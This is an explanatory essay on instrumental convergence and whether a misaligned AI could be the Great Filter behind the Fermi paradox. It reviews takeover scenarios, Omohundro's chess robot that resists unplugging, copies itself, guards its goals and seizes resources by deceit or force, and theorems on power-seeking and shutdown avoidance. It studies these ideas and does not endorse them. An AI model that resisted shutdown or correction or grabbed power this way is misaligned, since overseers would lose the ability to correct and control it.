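# Instrumental convergence and whether an AI that destroys its civilisation must be an expansionist, goal-directed system

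## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rely on this claim. In these arguments, a system pursues some goal, removes the people in its way, and keeps gathering matter and energy until it has spread far beyond its original planet.

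If that picture is right, and civilisations commonly build AI that commonly destroys them, this would explain the absence of alien civilisations. But the AIs should still be out there, and nobody has seen them either. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, asks, "Why don't we see machines and AIs colonizing the galaxy?" and answers that machines will remain tools and will stop running once their makers have died out. Other writers conclude that AI cannot be the reason we see no alien civilisations. Which of them is right depends on whether an AI has to be a goal-directed, expansionist system to destroy the civilisation that built it. A goal-directed system, also called an agent, chooses actions because of their expected effect on some outcome. An expansionist system keeps extending its control over matter and energy, eventually beyond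 its home planet.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the apparent opportunity for life elsewhere and the absence of any sign of it. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Bostrom (2008) points out in *Where Are They?* that there are on the order of 100 billion stars in our galaxy and 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe, and many planetary systems are much older than ours.

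Age matters because crossing a galaxy is quick by astronomical standards. Bostrom thinks the most likely vehicle is the von Neumann probe, an uncrewed spacecraft, run by AI, that lands on a planet or asteroid, mines it, builds copies of itself and launches them onward. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth of the speed of light in about twenty million. The energy needed is modest too. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe at the slower speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collector in space could gather within a day. Nobody knows how to build such a probe yet, but if some civilisation learned how, even as recently as a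 hundred million years ago, it has had ample time to get here.

The economist Robin Hanson restated the paradox as a matter of odds. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) starts from the observation that nothing in our solar system or among the stars looks as though advanced life has rebuilt it. It then lists nine steps from dead matter to a visible expansion: the right kind of star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and a "colonization explosion". Since nothing we can see has completed the last step, at least one of the nine must be far less likely than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming lasting life that expands through space.

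The filter has to be extremely strong. Hanson suggests that it might consist of about nine hard biological steps, plus getting a suitable planet and avoiding self-destruction. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) calculate in *The Great Filter* that if each of these eleven steps had a one per cent chance of success, the probability of a given star producing a galaxy-colonising civilisation would be about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars. The one per cent probabilities are illustrative. Nobody has measured the probability of any of the biological steps, and nobody can with only one inhabited planet to study.

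An early filter lies in the steps behind us, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. A late filter is a large part of the Great Filter that acts on civilisations at or after our stage of development. The easier the early steps were, the more of the filter must lie ahead, which is why Bostrom hoped probes would find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets around one star, its origin could hardly be the improbable step. Wilman and colleagues expect a late filter to leave many planets with biosignatures (remotely detectable traces of life) but few or none with technosignatures (traces of technology). There may be several filters of similar strength, some early and some late. Hanson's personal guess is that most of the filter lies in biology.

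Some astronomers deny that there is a paradox because the search has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues reply that a colonisation explosion would have been hard to miss, even this early in the search. That is a good reply for civilisations that dismantle stars, but a weaker one for the expansion Ivliev expects, by small probes that use little energy and emit few signals.

AI is relevant here only as a late filter. If the filter is early, AI may still destroy us, but hardly anyone else will have survived long enough to build it, so the empty sky is almost no evidence of how dangerous AI is.

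### Goals, power and expansion

The usual statement of the instrumental convergence thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, hardly anyone values filing a tax return for its own sake, but people with quite different plans all do it because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly any plan. Bostrom's list of such aims for AI includes self-preservation, better technology and more resources. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of the thesis mathematically. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in it but suspects that it may be of limited use for prediction.

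The instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents tend to do. The picture of the all-consuming AI adds much to that claim and conflates three properties: having goals, taking power on the home planet, and expanding beyond it.

A system can have goals without seeking power. A route planner, for example, just selects roads according to their effect on arrival time. A more capable agent may choose not to seek power because it has other goals as well. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would serve many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. So even if power would be useful to an agent, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. A misaligned AI, one whose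 goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended, might lack such scruples, or it might just have a harmless quirk.

Power at home need not lead to expansion either. Hanson mentions imperial China, which had a strong central government and closed itself to exploration for a time. European competitors eventually did the exploring instead, and Hanson concludes that restraint seldom lasts where rivals are free to act differently. An AI in undisputed control of a planet would have no such rivals at home. It might also lack the means to leave. Ivliev treats machine industry that can maintain and extend itself in space, with little help from living beings, as a separate threshold, well beyond rockets and isolated space stations. An AI could defeat its makers long before reaching that threshold, and if it still depended on them for chips and electricity, it might never reach it.

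Expansion does not require goals. "Crabgrass does not colonize because it has a purpose," Hanson writes; whatever reproduces most comes to dominate. An AI without goals could spread in the same way if it copied itself with slight variations.

Bostrom argues that the three properties might still go together. Once an AI can build a single self-copying probe, one launch is enough to put a large part of the observable universe within its reach. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could then gain by collecting material elsewhere to build defences or run more computers. Bostrom makes exceptions for agents without easy access to space technology and for agents that face rivals of similar power. The examples of the route planner, imperial China and crabgrass show that a system can have some of the properties without the others, but not how often this would happen in advanced AI. What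 we should expect to see in the sky depends on that frequency, because a single expanding system could fill the galaxy.

### Collapse, extinction and loss of control

"Destroying a civilisation" can mean at least three things. Civilisational collapse is the loss of a civilisation's technological and social order, which may or may not end in extinction. Extinction means that nobody is left. Permanent loss of control means that people no longer decide what happens to them and cannot recover the ability to do so, though billions may live on, even in comfort. This could happen through a sudden seizure of power, or through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state without any single system seizing power.

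An event counts as part of the Great Filter only if it stops both people and machines from expanding lastingly beyond their planet, however severe it is for its victims. Hanson includes machine intelligences among the possible colonists, and writes that self-reproducing, space-travelling ones weighing less than a kilogram "seem possible within a few centuries".

By this standard most collapses are irrelevant. A collapse is a filter only if it is so severe that, in Hanson's words, "nothing was left to rise from the ashes and try again". Rome and the Maya cities fell, but a few centuries later other people were building larger cities. Bostrom calls a thousand years "a sneeze" in this context, because a species on a planet billions of years older than Earth could have failed a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago.

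Whether extinction ends a civilisation's expansion depends on what happens to the machines. If an AI kills its makers and then breaks down because nobody maintains it, expansion from that planet has ended, unless another intelligent species evolves there. If it kills them and launches probes, the planet has still produced an expanding civilisation, but one without its original inhabitants. This second possibility is the core of the visibility objection, which holds that AI cannot be the Great Filter because an AI that destroyed its makers would itself spread and be visible.

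Permanent loss of control can also be a filter, even if it kills nobody. Hanson counts a permanent ban on colonisation as a failure to pass the filter, and Bostrom's list of candidate filters includes a worldwide totalitarian regime that uses surveillance and mind control to protect itself from revolt. An AI would therefore be a filter if it kept humanity safe and well fed on Earth but forbade spaceflight for ever, but not if it exterminated humanity and then colonised the galaxy.

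A filter also has to stop nearly every civilisation. Bostrom argues that asteroid impacts are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck, and one expansionist civilisation is enough to fill the galaxy. A better candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster. AI could fit that description. But Hanson notes that even if only one world in a million at our stage avoided destroying itself, most of the Great Filter would remain to be explained. An AI that ruined half of all civilisations would therefore make almost no difference to how empty the sky looks.

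### Five candidate destroyers

Bostrom's 2008 list of possible late filters already included advanced weapons, an engineered pathogen and a superintelligent AI with destructive goals. AI could now play a different role in each of these.

The AI in the standard picture is a maximiser, a goal-directed system for which more of what it values is always better. A satisficer is a goal-directed system that stops once an outcome is good enough. Giving an AI a small target does not by itself make it a satisficer. Bostrom imagines a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it is trying to make success as probable as possible, it will keep counting the paperclips and acquiring resources for further checks, as long as it loses nothing it values by doing so. A satisficer would stop checking once it was fairly sure it had made 32.

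The other three candidates don't require an AI with plans of its own. Automated weapons could turn a crisis into a war faster than any human commander could intervene. With an AI-assisted pathogen, humans intend the harm and the AI supplies expertise. In an AI-run economy, people gradually hand over production, administration and planning until they can no longer run these things themselves or change their direction. Ivliev traces this worry to a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who warned that humans might become passengers in systems of their own making.

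The answers to the four questions in the table determine whether any of the five could be a late filter. To outlast its makers, an AI would have to be self-sufficient, meaning it could maintain and reproduce its own hardware and power supply without human help. "Seen" means seen by astronomers on another planet. The cells are blank because the answers are disputed.

| Candidate destroyer | Does it need goals? | Could it outlast its makers? | Would it spread? | Would it be seen? |
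|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | | | | |
| Satisficer | | | | |
| Automated weapons | | | | |
| AI-assisted pathogen | | | | |
| AI-run economy | | | | |

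## AI as the Great Filter, and the objection that a destructive AI would be seen

Bostrom's 2008 list of possible late filters included AI among several others. The radio astronomer Garrett (2024) later made the fullest case that AI is the filter. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and that they all develop AI early on. It argues that AI arrives before a civilisation can live on more than one planet, so if AI goes badly wrong, no one is beyond its reach.

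### A race between AI and space travel

AI progress depends mostly on computation and data, and Garrett thinks AI could in theory improve itself almost without physical constraints. Energy and materials limit space travel, and a settlement must also keep its inhabitants healthy in a hostile environment. Some forecasters expect AI to overtake human intelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement off Earth may take many decades or centuries. If other civilisations face the same difficulties, nearly all of them go through a period when they have dangerous AI but live on only one planet.

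Garrett describes two ways such a civilisation could end. In one, rival groups build AI into autonomous weapons and into the systems that guide military decisions in real time, well before any AI is superintelligent. These systems operate so quickly that a conflict escalates far beyond what anyone intended, and a global thermonuclear war destroys the civilisation and its AI.

The other way is a takeover by a superintelligence. Today's AI may need living beings to keep it going, but Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. It would outpace any oversight and might see its makers as a nuisance because they use a lot of energy and space. It could then kill them, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that brain-computer interfaces would give an AI a reason to keep its makers alive, because bodies are fragile and need complicated maintenance.

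Garrett proposes settling other planets, so that a disaster on one leaves people elsewhere who can learn from it. Remote outposts could also serve as isolated test sites for AI. Settlement would protect against a war or a virus much better than against a superintelligence that could follow the settlers. Garrett also expects AI to be key to making space settlement possible, which would shorten the dangerous period, though no one knows by how much.

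### What the Drake equation can and cannot show

To compare this scenario with what astronomers have found, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which Frank Drake devised in the 1960s. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that are transmitting radio signals at any one time:

N = R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> the average number of planets per system that could support life. f<sub>l</sub> is the fraction of those planets on which life appears, f<sub>i</sub> the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and f<sub>c</sub> the fraction of those that produce a civilisation with radio. L is the number of years such a civilisation transmits.

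Astronomers know the first three terms fairly well, and their product is about 0.1. Nobody knows the next three. Garrett sets their product at 0.1 too, as optimistic astronomers commonly do, but notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. This gives N ≈ 0.01 L. If AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years of radio, N is between one and two. On these figures, the galaxy contains hardly anyone besides us at any given moment. The most sensitive radio telescopes look at only a tiny patch of sky, and ordinary radio leakage like Earth's would be very hard to detect even from nearby stars, so it is unsurprising that searches have found nothing.

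The equation shows that short-lived civilisations are compatible with silence, but not that civilisations are short-lived, because the value of L comes from the argument about timing. With the biologists' lower figures, long-lived civilisations are compatible with silence too. If the three unknown fractions multiply to one in ten million instead of one in ten, each civilisation could transmit for 100 million years and the galaxy would still contain only one on average. A civilisation can also stop transmitting without dying, for example by moving its communications from broadcasts to cables.

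A more serious problem for the takeover scenario is that the equation counts only the civilisations transmitting now, not what earlier ones left behind. N ≈ 0.01 L means that a new civilisation starts transmitting about once a century. If that rate had held steady, ten million would have started transmitting in the past billion years. A short L could explain why we hear none of them, but if even one left behind machines that spread, those machines have had time to fill the galaxy.

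Garrett grants that a post-biological civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread through the galaxy despite long travel times. Breakthrough Starshot, a programme to send very light electronic craft to the nearest star, might make its first successful attempt before the end of this century. Astronomers see no civilisations that span whole star systems or galaxies, and Garrett takes this as further support for a filter that stops civilisations within a few centuries.

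The absence of detectable civilisations does support a filter of some kind. But it counts against the takeover scenario, since a superintelligence that had removed its makers could go on to build a civilisation we could detect. Garrett's conclusion refers to the demise of both the biological and the post-biological civilisation. A nuclear war could end both, but Garrett never explains what would kill the superintelligence after a takeover. The race between AI and space travel doesn't explain it either, because the AI could still leave the planet long after its makers were gone.

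### Bailey's second species

*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023), written for the American intelligence community, had reached a similar view by elimination. Bailey sets aside natural disasters, citing a 2019 estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. Bailey also rejects the idea that life rarely gets started, on the principle that we should treat Earth as a typical planet of its kind. That leaves dangers civilisations create for themselves. Bailey thinks a filter has to strike too fast for anyone to adapt, whereas climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Bailey also discounts nuclear weapons, because they are hard to build and partly controlled, and we have lived with them for decades. The remaining candidates are emerging technologies that are harder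 to control, above all AI.

The step about life is the weak one, because our own case cannot show that planets where life begins are common. Anyone who wonders about the question lives on such a planet, however rare they are. The extinction figures don't show this either, because they concern a species that had already got through all the biological steps. Bailey also treats nuclear war and AI as competing explanations, although in Garrett's war scenario AI sets off the nuclear war.

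Bailey's AI has both the design objectives that its programmers give it and "agentic goals" that it comes to pursue itself, which Bailey thinks would be harder to control. An advanced AI would then be like a second intelligent species on the planet, and Bailey recalls how badly the Neanderthals fared alongside modern humans. Bailey uses two of Bostrom's theses to answer the objection that an AI might have no urge to conquer, since that urge is a product of evolution. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so we can't count on an intelligent machine to want what we want. By instrumental convergence, it would also have reasons to compete with us for power and resources, where one side's gain is often the other's loss.

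An AI like that is also the kind most likely to spread into space. Bailey considers whether the filter could be a competitive AI from another world, "now moving through the cosmos" and exterminating any living species that makes itself known, and concludes that it may be unwise to signal our existence. Bailey's original hypothesis was that each civilisation falls to its own AI, whereas in this one a single AI, or a few, would kill them all. That might explain why we hear nobody, but it doesn't fit well with the motive Bailey gives the AI. A machine in search of resources could take a planet without waiting for its inhabitants to start broadcasting. If it has been travelling for hundreds of millions of years, it is hard to see why it left Earth alone.

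### The visibility objection

The main objection to these proposals is older than either paper. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. If AI is the main part of the Great Filter, many civilisations have reached our stage and then built an AI that destroyed them.
2. An AI able to destroy its makers would usually outlast them.
3. At least some of the surviving AIs would expand into space, because more matter and energy would help them with almost any goal.
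4. We would see such an expansion, or it would already have reached us and we would not be here.
5. We are here, and we see no such expansion.
6. So AI is not the main part of the Great Filter.

The argument depends heavily on the words "at least some" in the third premise, so someone who defends AI as the filter has to say that almost none of these machines ever spread. One participant in a 2012 discussion of the objection found this absurd because it replaces the assumption that all living civilisations decide not to colonise the galaxy with the assumption that all robots decide not to.

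Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, a 4 November post on the blog Overcoming Bias, credits the point to Katja Grace. Her undergraduate thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010), applied three rival principles for reasoning from our own position as observers and found that they imply a greater risk of human extinction than we would otherwise expect. Hanson took the result seriously and looked for the source of the danger. He argued that unfriendly AI (the older name for misaligned AI), which many readers would suggest, could not be part of a future filter if it was powerful and left its mark on the universe, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". The paperclips refer to the stock example of an AI that turns everything within reach into some trivial product.

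For the same reason, Hanson excluded the risk that our descendants' values will drift from ours, and fast-spreading "grey goo" (tiny self-copying machines that consume whatever they touch). The remaining risks from Bostrom's survey were slow-spreading grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarianism that ends growth, and hostile aliens. So the objection rules out an AI that takes over and spreads, but not automated weapons, an AI-assisted pathogen, or a totalitarian government that uses AI for surveillance.

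*What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument. It pointed to the absence of "paper-clippers burning the cosmic commons" and suggested that unfriendly AI might therefore not be the most dangerous risk we face. The SIAI, or Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worked on that risk. Lewis (2012) gave the best-known statement of the objection in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, starting from Hanson's remark that the coming disaster could not be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". Lewis pointed out that an AI that kills its makers and spreads is itself a form of the expanding, lasting life whose absence we are trying to explain. Lewis reposted the piece in January 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*.

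One reader commented that people at the Singularity Institute had always taken this for granted, and another asked who had ever argued the opposite. At the time, the examples were a blogger and an entry in Wikipedia's list of explanations for the Fermi paradox. Bailey and Garrett have since argued the opposite at length, but neither addresses the objection directly.

In August 2014 Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, summed up the argument by saying that either the Great Filter is early or AI is hard. If an AI could easily colonise the universe, then whatever stops civilisations from spreading must stop them before they build one. And if AI is easy enough for a civilisation like ours to build soon, most of the filter must already be behind us. Each advance in AI since 2014 has made it harder to believe that AI is hard. Civilisations might instead die out just before they build AI,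 but this would take a remarkably well-timed disaster, since different civilisations probably develop their technologies in different orders.

The objection's second premise fails for Garrett's war scenario, since the AI dies along with its makers. But to be a filter, such a war must also destroy nearly every civilisation. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, doubts on this ground that nuclear war or global warming could be the answer, and finds it hard to believe that even unfriendly AI would befall almost every advanced civilisation. Garrett would presumably reply that all civilisations face the same rapid change and will probably all misjudge it. But even if they all misjudge AI, it doesn't follow that nearly all of them will have a war that leaves no survivors. Hanson thinks refuges would work against most of the dangers on the shortened list, because a pandemic or a nuclear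 war isn't intelligent and can't hunt down the people inside. A hostile superintelligence could, so it would kill much more reliably than an automated war, but it would also still be there afterwards for astronomers to find.

### Why a late filter and a dangerous AI pull against each other

Lewis also draws a stronger conclusion, that the more you believe "the Great Filter lies ahead", the less you should believe "expansionist AI is a major threat to us", and vice versa.

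If the filter lies ahead, many civilisations have reached our stage and then been stopped. If expansionist AI were the usual cause, a great many AIs would now be spreading through space. We see none, so something else must usually stop these civilisations, and it is more likely than expansionist AI to destroy us. But if expansionist AI is what usually destroys civilisations like ours, very few such civilisations can ever have existed, or we would see their AIs. Most of the filter must then lie in the steps behind us.

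*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses this reasoning to argue that there is no good reason to worry about the conventional AI scenario, but many good reasons to worry about the Great Filter. According to the post, unless we are unique, something will halt our growth before we scale up by another five to seven orders of magnitude. It may be self-destruction, but it can't be an indifferent machine that seeks unlimited resources.

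The argument depends on the condition "unless we are unique". Lewis gives an example in which we almost are. In it, a planet has a one in a googol (10^100) chance of producing intelligent life, and an intelligent species has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI. AI would then destroy nine out of ten civilisations, but civilisations would be so rare that we would never see the results. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* therefore went too far when it suggested that an absence of paperclippers might mean AI is no longer the top risk. We can draw that conclusion only if we already have reason to think that civilisations are common.

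In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller (2018) formally models the Great Filter and an unfriendly AI as anti-correlated risks, with humanity in danger from at most one of them. Miller concludes that if we have evidence for both, we should possibly be more optimistic about our long-term survival than if we had convincing evidence for only one.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a late filter awaits us, a 10 per cent chance that an expansionist AI does, and an 80 per cent chance that neither does. We have an alarm for each danger. There is a 90 per cent chance that both alarms work perfectly and a 10 per cent chance that both are broken, in which case each has an independent 50 per cent chance of sounding. If only the filter alarm sounds, the alarms probably work, and the chance that we face neither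 danger drops to about 17 per cent. If both sound, they must be broken, because working alarms would never sound together. We have then learned nothing about either danger, so the chance that we face neither is still 80 per cent.

The result depends on the evidence being of this all-or-nothing kind. Suppose that instead of alarms we have two independent pieces of suggestive evidence, each nine times as likely to appear if its danger is real as if it isn't. The first piece, for a late filter, lowers the chance that we face neither danger from 80 to 44 per cent. The second, for an expansionist AI, lowers it to 31 per cent. Real arguments about AI and about the Great Filter look more like evidence of this suggestive kind, and each could be wrong for reasons unrelated to the other. So Miller's "possibly" matters, and someone who finds both sets of arguments fairly persuasive shouldn't take much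 comfort from their conflict.

### Exceptions to the objection

Readers of Lewis's post proposed several ways an AI could destroy its makers and still not be seen. One suggested an AI told to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the sun lasts. It could stimulate everyone's pleasure centres, work out how to blow up the sun, and shut itself down with its task complete. Another reader objected that, as in Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips, the AI would try to make success more certain. It would send out probes that need few resources, in case the job on the sun went wrong or aliens tried to repair it. The first reader's AI would also have to be typical, because if even a modest share of AIs had open-ended goals, we would expect to see those.

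Another possible exception is an AI that expands at very nearly the speed of light. Its probes would arrive only shortly after the first light from its expansion, so very few observers would see it before it reached them. That would weaken the fourth premise, but it would not explain why nobody reached Earth long ago.

The case for a hidden superintelligence rests on fear of other superintelligences. *The Dark Planet*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the galaxy may contain older and much stronger powers that destroy anyone who gives away their position. A new AI that suspected this would make stealth its first priority. It might dismantle its makers' radio beacons, and it wouldn't surround a star with energy collectors, because they would reveal its position. From a distance, its computers could look like cold, dead rock.

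Readers of Lewis's post tried to work out when hiding makes sense, and one proposed a simple game. A hundred players sit in separate rooms, and nobody knows which of them is the strongest. Each player chooses to expand or hide. If the strongest player expands, that player wins a large prize and the rest get nothing. If the strongest player hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

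Suppose you expect all the others to hide. If you expand, you have a one in a hundred chance of being the strongest and winning the large prize, and otherwise you get nothing. So expanding is worth it on average only if the large prize is more than a hundred times the small one, and a cautious player would want even more than that. If the large prize is less than a hundred times the small one, everyone hiding is a stable outcome, but so is everyone expanding. If you expect all the others to expand, you can win something only if you are the strongest, and in that case you do better by expanding too. The game can therefore explain why hidden AIs in a galaxy would stay hidden, but not why they would all have started out hiding without a way to agree on it.

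An AI that wants to stay hidden also has to leave most of the energy from stars uncollected. As another reader pointed out, collecting it on a large scale gives off waste heat that is visible from far away and takes a lot of resources to conceal. In a galaxy like this one, two of the aims that Bostrom expects of nearly any agent, self-preservation and the acquisition of resources, would conflict.

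## The case that most goals lead an AI to seek power and resources

The idea that nearly any capable agent would protect itself and gather resources owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do great harm, because advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom adopted the idea but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a system would feel and might resist by willpower. Both arguments apply even to an AI that feels nothing, as long as it can work out which steps would help it reach its goal.

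### A chess robot with only one goal

Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. Its utility function, the numerical score it gives each possible outcome, depends only on how many games it wins against good opponents. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) works out what such a robot would have reason to do.

A chess robot can't win any more games if an engineer unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it expects the engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the engineer permanently, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has a reason to back up its data and keep copies of itself in several places. The robot doesn't need to fear death to do any of this, because its survival matters only as a means of winning chess games. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that a nine-year-old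 nephew followed this reasoning easily, while some adults at lectures stood up red-faced to dispute it.

The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. If someone rewrote its utility function to include checkers, its future self would play less chess, which is a bad outcome by its current standards. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentions an exception, an agent that deters attackers by giving itself a visible taste for revenge, even where revenge would leave it worse off. A system might also accept a partial change of goals to avoid being destroyed.

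Self-improvement is useful to the robot because it only has to develop a better search algorithm once, and the algorithm then helps in every later game. Omohundro doubts that prohibiting self-improvement would prevent it, because a system barred from changing its own code could build another system to run the improved version. A system would also benefit from removing inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up anywhere better. But intelligence is worth having only while there is a use for it. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

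Resources help the robot play better chess, because more computing power allows a deeper search and money buys chess books and tutors. It benefits from getting them early, since it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. If someone else already has them, the robot can trade, deceive, steal or kill to get them, and its utility function gives it no reason to prefer trade except that trade may use fewer resources.

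Bostrom's similar list of convergent means includes keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, and better technology, which lets an agent get more out of the matter and energy it already has. Bostrom also applies the argument to people: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." By 2014 Bostrom had drawn a much stronger conclusion, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes: "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe".

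The chess robot makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the robot has no goal besides chess. Omohundro's remedy is to add concern for others to the utility function and back it up with laws, much as human societies restrain sociopaths. The example establishes that a harmless-sounding goal does not make a system safe by itself, but it leaves open how many of the systems people actually build would resemble the robot.

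### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Critics found such stories preposterous. Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave us alone, and Mark Waser argued that most goals would also lead an AI to cooperate and trade. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to find out when an agent would leave a place alone.

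They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources, and some produce them. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

U = U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> + … + U<sub>n</sub>

Each term depends only on the final state of its region. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. The agent picks the plan with the highest total among those its resources allow. Extra resources can add plans but never remove any, so they can't make the agent worse off.

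Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from a region the agent is indifferent to when two conditions hold. First, the agent can run an operation there that returns more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Second, the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. A plan that takes nothing from the region forgoes that improvement and gets nothing in return, so it can't be the best plan.

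They extend the result to an agent that cares about the region, but less than it values using the region's resources elsewhere. If the best and worst conditions in region 1 differ by 5 points of utility, and its resources are worth 8 points elsewhere, the agent still takes them. If the resources are worth only 3 points, the theorem no longer applies.

A toy model called the "Bit Universe" shows how an agent can have reason to rearrange a region whether or not it values what is there. Each region is a row of bits. The agent scores points for bits set to 1, and regions can have different weights. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. In a region with zero weight, the agent destroys every bit or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to work on. In a region with positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 and either flips or destroys the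 others. If people live in either kind of region and want its bits arranged differently, they are unlikely to get their way.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that plentiful resources elsewhere would keep the agent away from Earth only if taking Earth's resources used up more than it yielded. They think this implausible, because each square metre of land receives on the order of 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about another 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy. In response to Waser, they find that the agent trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

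They call their theorems mathematically easy, and the conclusion is close to the assumptions. The model is useful mainly because it shows what a sceptic has to deny. An agent might leave us alone because it cares enough about what happens to us, because taking our resources would use too many of its own, or because it doesn't look for the best possible plan at all. The model's agent can work out the consequences of every plan, whereas real systems have to find their plans with limited time and knowledge. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its destruction only crudely.

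### Power as a range of options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what agents would do across all possible goals. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. A higher γ makes the agent more patient.

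Their definition of power starts from the everyday idea that money is power because it helps with so many different plans. The power of a state is the average, over a range of reward functions, of the best result an agent could achieve from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward from state s under the best policy. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

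An agent with two buttons illustrates the definition of power. One button shuts it down permanently. The other takes it to a hallway with three doors, each leading to a room where it will stay for ever. Each of these four end states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The reward for shutdown averages 1/2, so the shutdown state's power is 1/2. From the hallway, the agent can choose the room with the highest reward, which averages 3/4, so the hallway's power is 3/4.

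If the agent is very patient, only the place where it ends up matters. Shutdown is then the best choice only if its reward is the highest of the four. Since all four rewards are drawn from the same distribution, this happens one time in four. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would happen one time in a hundred.

The same count works without probabilities. Four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be distributed among shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways, and only six of those put the 10 on shutdown. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counting rearrangements like these.

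The agent's patience matters a good deal here. An agent that cares only about the next step compares shutdown with the hallway and ignores the rooms behind it, so it chooses shutdown half the time, however many doors there are.

The general theorem covers much larger environments. Suppose that everything an agent could do from state X has a counterpart, after some relabelling, among its options from state Y. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the agent more power at Y as give it more power at X. Turner and colleagues also prove that, under some further conditions, the action that keeps more options open is optimal at least as often as the alternative. They conclude that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for a very patient agent to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive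 leaves thousands of possible futures. Most ways of scoring these outcomes make it best to avoid the ghost, even though hardly any of those scoring methods resemble the game's real one.

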